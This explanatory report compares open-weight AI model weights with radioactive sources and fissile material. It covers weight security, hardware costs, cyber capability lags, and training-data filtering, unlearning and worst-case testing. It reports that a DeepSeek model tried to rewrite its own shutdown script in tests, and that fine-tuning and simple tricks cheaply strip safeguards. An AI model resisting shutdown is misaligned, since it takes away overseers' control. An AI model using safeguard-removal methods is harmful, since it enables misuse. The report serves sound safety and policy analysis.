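It is hard to say how many accidents the agreement has prevented. In 11 of the 1,497 finds by the end of 2013, a source had already entered the production process. The other finds cannot all count as prevented accidents, because many objects were too weak to do much damage and workers might have noticed some without a monitor. Spain also had no systematic monitoring before 1998, so there is no reliable earlier accident rate for comparison. CSN argues that the agreement also helps after a source has been melted, because prepared companies contain it sooner and produce less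 waste.

### What each measure asks of people

| | Replacement | Take-back | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Buys, powers and maintains a new machine | Asks for collection and sometimes pays | Does nothing, but scrap companies must scan and report |
| Maker | Develops a substitute that does the job | Accepts returns, sometimes decades later | Does nothing |
| State | Sets a deadline and may pay for removal | Provides storage and pays for ownerless sources | Equips borders and collects what people find |
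| Main weakness | Some uses have no good substitute | The holder may never ask | Shielding can hide a source |

Replacement requires the most from the holder at the start, but once the caesium is gone, nobody at the hospital has to guard it or keep track of it. Its effect on terrorism is as hard to measure as the effect of monitors on accidents, because NNSA can count the machines it removes but nobody knows how many of them a thief would have taken. The case for replacement rests on the damage that stolen caesium could cause, and it is strongest where a hospital can get an equally good machine.

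Take-back is better suited to the neglect behind the accidents in Brazil and Thailand. Cheap collection could have removed both machines years before anyone opened them. Portal monitors at steelworks would have been too late to prevent the deaths, because the victims handled the sources in homes and junkyards. A detector in the junkyard could have helped, but even Spain's 2020 decree recommends but does not require one at sites that process 1,000 tonnes of scrap a year or less.

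## Do model weights resemble fissile material or scattered sources?

Before publication, the weights of a leading AI model resemble fissile material. Few organisations can afford to make them, and the developer can keep them in a few guarded places. After publication, they are closer to radioactive sources, because many ordinary people and companies hold them and most have a good use for them. Weights differ from both materials in that anyone who has the file can copy it.

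Kimi K3 went from the first situation to the second in eleven days. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced the model on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own servers. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. In its announcement, Moonshot called K3 the first open model of about that size and conceded that it trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 27 July Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so they would fit on a portable drive.

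### Protecting weights before release

Few companies could have trained K3. Moonshot has not disclosed what hardware it used, but *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, assumes the company had thousands of high-end chips.

A developer that wants to keep its weights private has to stop people from copying them. It can store few copies, encrypt them and let very few employees read the files, since most staff only need to send the model questions. The servers must decrypt the weights to run the model, but some chips can do this in a sealed-off area that even the server's administrator cannot read. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists such chips among the protections against theft.

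The developer can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a file the size of K3 in about 3.5 hours:

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits a second ≈ 12,500 seconds

With a limit of 10 megabits a second, the copying would take about two weeks, giving security staff more time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee with a portable drive.

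Stocktaking is central to securing plutonium, but it can't detect the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. The developer has to rely on records of who opened the files and what data left the network. Russian police recovered the uranium stolen from Podolsk and Murmansk, but a developer can never be sure it has recovered every copy of stolen weights.

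Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them (distillation). The developer can watch for customers who send suspiciously many questions, but any access it sells reveals some of what the model can do.

These protections would have made little difference to K3, because Moonshot had already promised to publish it. They matter for models that the developer intends to keep private or has not yet decided whether to release.

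### What changes after release

Several companies, including Fireworks and Together AI, offered K3 on their own servers from the first day, according to 张 (2026) in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*. Demand for such services is large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day by August. They consider K3 capable of much of the programming work that companies buy from Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models.

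In this respect K3 is like a moisture gauge. But a regulator can track a strong radioactive source by its serial number, whereas copies of K3 are identical, and anyone who shares a copy keeps their own. Recovering 99% of a country's lost caesium sources would remove most of the danger, but if a regulator deleted 99% of the copies of K3, anyone who still had one could replace the deleted copies within days.

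Moonshot still has some influence over businesses. TechInformed reports that the K3 licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but that these conditions do not cover purely internal use. The licence gives Moonshot no practical control over a criminal running a private copy.

| | Unreleased weights | Published weights | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
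| Holders | The developer and perhaps its cloud provider | Anyone who downloads them | Fissile material, then radioactive sources |
| Ordinary use | Through the developer's servers | On any suitable hardware | Radioactive sources, after release |
| Cost of obtaining them | Training a model, or stealing one | A download | Fissile material, then neither |
| Signs of a theft | Access records and network traffic | Nobody needs to steal them | Neither |
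| Detection at a distance | None | None | Neither |
| Copying | Free, for anyone who gets in | Free for everyone | Neither |
| Change over time | None in the file | None in the file | Fissile material |
| Recovery | Reliable only if nobody has made a copy | Impossible in practice | Neither |

### How much hardware a copy needs

K3 is free to download but costs money to run. Hardware would be a chokepoint if every user needed equipment that only a few actors controlled.

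The published files use about 4.5 bits for each weight:

1.56 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ (2.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.5

To answer quickly, the chips need to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. K3 contains 896 smaller networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, but the 16 keep changing, so all 896 have to be ready. Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI work, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1

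Twelve chips could therefore just hold the model. Two servers with eight chips each would leave room for the data it is working on.

A company serving many customers would want more chips. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, says Moonshot recommends at least 64, which would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw 45 kilowatts. 张 puts the minimum cost at 2 million, apparently also in yuan. At the same price per chip, that would buy seven or eight, which would be enough only if each had more than 200 GB of memory, as some newer chips do.

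Renting would cost even less. At an assumed $4 an hour for each chip, sixteen would cost $64 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. The rental company could check who its customers are, but there are many such companies, and Gomes cites a count of 30 countries whose public cloud services offer suitable chips. He also describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up. At the price in the Chinese estimate, those chips would equip more than 60 installations of 64 chips. K3 also doesn't depend on Nvidia, because Huawei supported it on its own chips from the first day.

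A patient user could even do without these chips. K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, or some 58 GB. An ordinary server with two terabytes of memory, reading 400 GB a second, could produce at most about seven tokens a second:

400 ÷ 58 ≈ 7

Generating a million tokens would take around 40 hours. That is too slow for most automated hacking, but a page of written instructions would take a few minutes.

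Hardware is no obstacle for small models. One with 8 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 4 GB and runs on a laptop. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with versions for home computers, and free programs such as Ollama that run them. Small models are far weaker than K3.

However, the amount of hardware needed for a given ability can fall quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3. By October, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on one index of cyber capability. At four bits per weight it would need 160 GB, which fits on two H200 chips. In about three months, the hardware needed to run the most capable open-weight hacking model had dropped from twelve chips to two. The hardware requirement keeps K3 away from casual users, but it does little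 to stop anyone with money, and it may not last.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared their release dates with those of closed models that performed about as well.

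The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking in takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they have no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

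The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the comparison shows only which older model an open-weight model matches. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and the institute did not predict when open-weight models would catch up to them.

K3 was too new for this estimate, but the institute tested it soon afterwards with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten tries. In another test, which used 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to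 run its own code, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The assessment does not convert these results into months.

A later estimate, published in October in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The newest closed models scored 171. These results do not show that the lag had grown since July, because Epoch combines different tests and some scores are based on only a few of them.

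Anthropic described a smaller gap. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after its announcement. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3.

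All these figures depend on the choice of test. Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring every generation of models on one fixed set of tests, because each test suits models from a particular period. Once old and new models can both do nearly every task, the scores cannot show how far apart they are. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the UK institute's hardest simulated network. A lag of about half a year is a reasonable working figure for cyber capability, though it may not hold for other dangerous abilities.

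### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. For a gang trying to break into small companies' networks, an assessor would estimate how often the gang would succeed with K3, then subtract how often it would succeed with the best alternative, such as GLM-5.2 or ordinary hacking software. If GLM-5.2 never completes the simulated attack and K3 completes it one time in ten, K3 adds ten percentage points to the success rate. An equally capable model released a week after K3 would add almost nothing.

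A short lag weakens the case for holding back a single open-weight model, because a rival may soon publish one that is just as capable. It also leaves defenders less time. Suppose patches are ready when a new closed model appears, and hospitals each update their systems every six months, on different dates. All of them would have the patches after ten months, but only two-thirds would after four. Anthropic used such a head start in 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

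Estimates of the marginal risk of an open release depend heavily on what counts as already available. A hosted model may be as capable as an open-weight one, but its provider can refuse requests and close accounts. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on the protected Claude models. Treating a hosted model's abilities as freely available would therefore underestimate the marginal risk.

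Comparing each release only with the previous one also hides gradual change. Five releases that each raised the gang's success rate by five percentage points might each look acceptable, yet together they would raise it by 25 points. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024.

Some of the extra capability goes to defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI system breached it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both points seem right, which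 suggests that the balance depends on who is defending. Most hospitals, unlike Hugging Face, don't have engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack.

### Objections to the comparison

Governments can lock up plutonium or a caesium capsule without restricting speech, but weights are information, and governments may not be free to stop people from publishing them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the constitution protects computer source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that courts should consider what the code can do. Weights are a harder case because, as 快刀青衣 points out, a programmer can read source code line by line, whereas weights are enormous tables of numbers. Still, researchers study weights and build on them, so a ban on publishing them would restrict research as well as a product.

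Most uses of AI models are harmless, which is a good reason not to treat published weights like plutonium. Most uses of radioactive sources are harmless too, and regulators control them without banning them. But a few malicious users can get and share weights much more easily than radioactive sources. Suppose three million people download a model and one in 100,000 wants to misuse it. Those 30 people do not have to steal anything, and each can give copies to others. Careful hospitals reduce the number of lost sources, but making the other 2,999,970 users more careful would not stop these 30.

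Models also become outdated, which makes their lack of decay less important. A model that finds flaws in 2026 software will find fewer as companies fix them, and attackers will switch to newer models. Recalling K3 would achieve little once a better model was free to download. But models become outdated much less reliably than radioactive sources decay. Many small, weakly defended networks go years without updates, and the joint British and American assessment concluded that K3 can attack such networks when given initial access. Help with making a poison would stay dangerous much longer, because software updates can't protect people from it.

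### Controls on large computing clusters

If published weights cannot be controlled like fissile material, governments might still control the places that produce them. Large computing clusters are the nearest thing AI has to enrichment plants, being expensive, few in number and hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model needs stricter oversight if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is:

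training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

By this estimate, K3 would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take only 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Gomes argues that such rules work well for the companies that train the most advanced models but miss much of what happens to smaller ones.

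They also miss changes to existing models. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on two thousand examples of a thousand tokens each is enough to weaken its safeguards, and takes about 10¹⁷ calculations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Someone who downloads K3 benefits from Moonshot's entire training run without needing a cluster.

Decentralised training could make large runs harder to find. Developers normally put chips in one building because they exchange data constantly. With newer methods, separate sites train on their own for a while and then combine their results, so slower connections are enough. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 20,000 chips reach the legal threshold in about two weeks. Twenty sites with 1,000 chips each could reach it in roughly the same time if coordination caused little delay. The threshold would still apply, but inspectors would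 have to find twenty modest data centres instead of one very large one.

These arguments weaken the case for controls on using models more than the case for controls on creating the most capable ones. The best small models still trail the largest, and someone has to train a leading model before anyone can fine-tune it. Monitoring large computing clusters can therefore alert governments to a powerful new model and give them a chance to act before its release.

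Gomes would extend control to the chips, which could log large training runs and limit unapproved work. He acknowledges that older hardware is a problem. Chips without these features will stay in use for years, and a laptop that can run a 4 GB model today will still be able to run it.

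## How much protection can be built into weights before release?

Developers can filter a dangerous subject out of a model's training data, which protects against far more tampering than the safeguards they add after training. But in experiments so far, anyone with the missing material could probably have restored the knowledge for about $100 or less in computing time. Filtering also works better for knowledge few people need, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, than for skills many people need, such as finding flaws in software.

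### What a download leaves behind

The filters and monitoring that protect a hosted model run on the provider's servers, so they do not come with the downloaded weights. A developer can release an open-weight model with a classifier, a second program that screens questions and answers, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can easily switch the classifier off. Tse and colleagues still see some value in publishing one, because it helps prevent accidental misuse and gives honest companies something to build on.

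Refusal training stays in the weights after release. It teaches the model to decline dangerous requests but does not remove what the model learned earlier. Further training can undo the refusals with little data or money. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone without the skill to do this can download one of those versions.

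A safeguard in the weights is therefore only as good as its tamper resistance, which is the amount of further training or editing needed to undo it. Researchers usually measure this by fine-tuning the protected model on the forbidden subject and counting how many tokens or training steps it takes to match an unprotected model. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights.

### Leaving material out of the training data

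Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next token in large amounts of text. If that text leaves out a subject, the model has no knowledge of it for later training to restore, so an attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on several models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to dangerous subjects, as a stand-in for real weapons information, and then tested the models on that material.

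The researchers used a language model to list suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents. They kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms and sent the rest to a classifier, which judged whether the text was about the forbidden subject. A food hygiene leaflet might contain two of the terms and still pass. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

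Testing what the models had learned was also difficult, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test. The researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version that did not show the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense, although such tests could miss some losses of ability.

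The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the forbidden biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models either, but it quickly undid those safeguards in other models, which is a risk for firms like the clinic software company.

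The main gap is that a filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A search tool could supply such text automatically. The researchers think this gives an attacker limited help, because anyone who can find the paper can also read it. But human experts search more effectively than novices, and Casper and colleagues knew of no test comparing large filtered and unfiltered models on difficult real tasks when both can search.

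Filtering is also less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at withholding knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because abuse requires no specialised facts, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. They also tried teaching their models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the forbidden subject instead of lowering them.

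A developer has to get the filter right before an expensive training run, and may not discover a mistake until the run ends. The filter also has to cover text generated by other models. The American company Thinking Machines used output from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

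### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model already has. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it uses to work out a response. In one common method, the developer trains the model so that text on the dangerous subject produces random numbers, while text on other subjects produces the same numbers as before. The model then responds to questions on the dangerous subject with nonsense.

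Some versions are designed to resist relearning. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model to recover the knowledge, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning recovers less. This approach is attractive because the developer can apply it to a finished model without repeating pretraining.

The results have been disappointing. The inventors of these methods often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One likely reason is that each inventor trains against a narrow range of attacks, and other researchers try different ones. More resistant methods tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning hides dangerous knowledge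 without removing it.

Unlearning can still add some protection beyond filtering. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two and got models that resisted answering even when the prompt contained the dangerous text. But none of the team's defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### Results from 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the rest of an article with one medical paragraph could stay in the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models small enough for them to train cannot do anything very dangerous. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document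 filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

These figures describe how little medicine the model knows at release, not how hard it is to teach it medicine afterward. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model trained on filtered data can still recognise dangerous questions well enough to refuse them. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

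In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pretraining text and also trained the model against some of the removed documents. After every 50 steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
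|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with size. But the absolute amounts are tiny. By the usual rule of thumb, retraining the largest model would take:

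6 × 1.03 × 10⁹ weights × 2.09 × 10⁶ tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations

A single chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would finish in about half a minute.

Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted tampering for up to 305 million, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text. A model can probably get better at this partly by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions. Measurements of tamper resistance are therefore hard to compare unless the tests are the same.

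Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that work with proteins instead of words. Developers often publish the weights of such models, and some already leave viruses out of the training data. Leaving out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses but had little effect on their performance with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost $47 to $79 in chip time. Fine-tuning it took three to six times as much computing as fine-tuning a model about a fifth of the size, so the cost rose roughly in line with model size.

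Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text and that 10,000 training steps are enough. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models resisted 10,000 steps, so the true cost may be higher. But ten times as much training would still cost less than $1,000, and the paper acknowledges that anyone able to run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands more.

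The largest model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. If 305 million tokens were also enough to retrain a filtered model of K3's size, the work would take:

6 × 104 × 10⁹ weights used per token × 305 × 10⁶ tokens ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ calculations

That is about 130 hours of chip time, or roughly $530 at $4 an hour, though the attacker would need many chips working together. Larger models may need more or less text.

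Preparing the text to retrain a filtered model could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the chips. The biology test and related datasets that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect. Filtering therefore protects best against novices, who don't know what to look for, and less well where the missing data is public, as viral protein sequences are. But once a skilled person retrains a filtered model and publishes the result, novices can download it.

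### Testing the worst case

Developers often test an open-weight model in the form they plan to release and report how often it refuses dangerous requests. That refusal rate is weak evidence of what someone could do with the weights. In worst-case testing, the developer removes the model's safeguards, trains it to be as dangerous as possible, and measures its capabilities before deciding whether to release the weights.

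The first large example was OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, and its general ability did not decline. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

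One biology test shows why the additional training was worth doing. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The biology version did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but the two were about equal in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

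Hacking ability improved very little, and no model in the study broke into the simulated company networks without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking itself.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Its safety advisory group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below that level too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given those other models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably underestimated what attackers could already do.

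The study also suggests that partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved the text in several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model can still learn a fact from the half that remains, so this result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed far more of the subject.

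Worst-case testing helps a developer decide whether to release the weights, but it does not make them safer. The result can become outdated, because attackers can apply better training methods to the same weights years later.

As far as Casper and colleagues knew in early 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published such tests before release. That July, Thinking Machines tested Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026), by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the fine-tuned model gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models offer.

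This test was less demanding than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes only removing the model's refusals, not training it further in biology or hacking. The company also reports its conclusion but not the scores, and Willison found the documentation published with the model much shorter than usual for an American AI company. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how large the margin was.

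Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.ai, call worst-case testing a necessary step before an open release. They report that vetted security partners evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 before the company published the weights, but they do not mention a test with the safeguards removed.

### When the dangerous skill is the useful one

Filtering training data resembles replacing caesium powder with caesium bound in glass or ceramic. In both cases the maker reduces the hazard once, before delivery, and nobody has to supervise the user. Both methods also have drawbacks, since the glass holds less caesium in the same space and the filtered model contains less information about biology.

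Glass is a more durable protection than filtering, because a thief would have to turn each stolen source back into powder separately, while one person can retrain a filtered model and share the result with everyone.

Switching to glass also inconveniences users fairly little, because no hospital needs its caesium to dissolve in water. The gamma rays, however, are both the danger and the reason for having the source. In an AI model, knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is more like the solubility, because few customers need it. The ability to find software flaws is like the gamma rays, because it is both dangerous and a reason to use the model.

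Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space meant for 64 characters without checking the name's length. A model that notices the missing check could help both a programmer who wants to add it and an attacker who wants to exploit the flaw. The model's developer could remove articles about hacking from the training data, but a good programming model might still notice the flaw.

OpenAI's hacking results support this. If its model failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks, a model that gets better at long tasks of any kind will probably get better at hacking too. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

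Thinking Machines expects biology to be easier, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere. It concedes that a capable enough model might work out what the filter removed. The filtering experiments can't show whether this would happen, because they used small models that reason far less well than the leading ones.

Even in biology, some people need the knowledge that filtering removes. A vaccine researcher may want a model that understands dangerous viruses. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, so they would be useless to a company that makes software for clinics. Filtering also affects neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's models lost some general biology knowledge, though much less than they lost in medicine.

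A developer could train the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a separate part of the weights, then remove that part before publishing and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale. If the removed knowledge included hacking, the public version could not help a hospital find flaws in its own software, and the hospital would have to apply for access to the complete model.

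## Who decides on an open release, and can releases be registered or stopped?

The company that trains a model usually decides whether to publish its weights. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek set out when it would refuse to publish, and China's government has begun registering some transfers of AI technology abroad. The United States has mostly not restricted published weights. Few companies can make a leading model, so a government can keep a register of releases. Stopping a release is realistic only before the first download, because nobody can keep track of the copies after that.

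### DeepSeek's rules for its own models

DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website on the evening of 3 December and had taken it down by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies that users had saved. DeepSeek may only be revising the policy, but for now outsiders have no official text to hold the company to.

Under the policy, DeepSeek approves a model separately for use on its own servers and for download, because the filters on its servers don't come with the weights. A model could therefore pass for one and fail for the other. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in November Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with a script for shutting it down. The model tried to rewrite the script 40% of the time without the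 filters and 12% with them.

DeepSeek therefore plans to test every model it wants to publish without these filters. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, the company compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then puts it in one of three tiers (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

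| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

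A model can be in L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. This prevents an average score from hiding one dangerous ability.

DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to assess how close the model comes to enabling an unacceptable harm. It considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The red lines come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, DeepSeek also promises to consider releasing in stages and to prefer safeguards that still work after release. The preference for lasting safeguards favours filtering the training data over adding a separate classifier, which a user can switch off.

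Another safeguard, the terms of use, looks weak. According to 程, DeepSeek relies partly on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that places no limits on how people use the files. DeepSeek would need to add separate terms to restrict use, and a criminal would ignore them.

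### What happens when a rival publishes something stronger

A radioactive source's category doesn't depend on what anyone else owns. The cobalt source in Samut Prakarn would have been just as dangerous if every other hospital had owned a stronger one. DeepSeek's tiers, by contrast, shift whenever another company releases a better model.

Suppose DeepSeek had a model that scored 165 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In April 2026 the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 162, so DeepSeek's model would have been in L3. By October the newest closed models scored 171 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, so DeepSeek's model would have been in L2. If a rival then published the weights of a model that scored 166, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis, even though its hacking ability would be the same as in April.

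So each stronger open release, meaning a model in L2 or L3, lowers the bar for the next one. Models in L1 don't have this effect, because they are weaker than something already available. The least careful developer can therefore lower the bar for everyone who uses a scale like this.

Comparing a model with what people can already download makes sense because it reflects the marginal risk. Comparing it with closed models is harder to defend, since their providers can block misuse. A better closed model may not help a criminal gang at all, yet it could still move DeepSeek's model from L3 to L2, where the company no longer has to document a safety margin.

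The comparison also leaves out the cost of running a model. If DeepSeek made a model that was slightly weaker than Kimi K3 but ran on a laptop instead of a dozen expensive chips, it would be in L1. Many more people could use it for an attack, so the marginal risk could be considerable.

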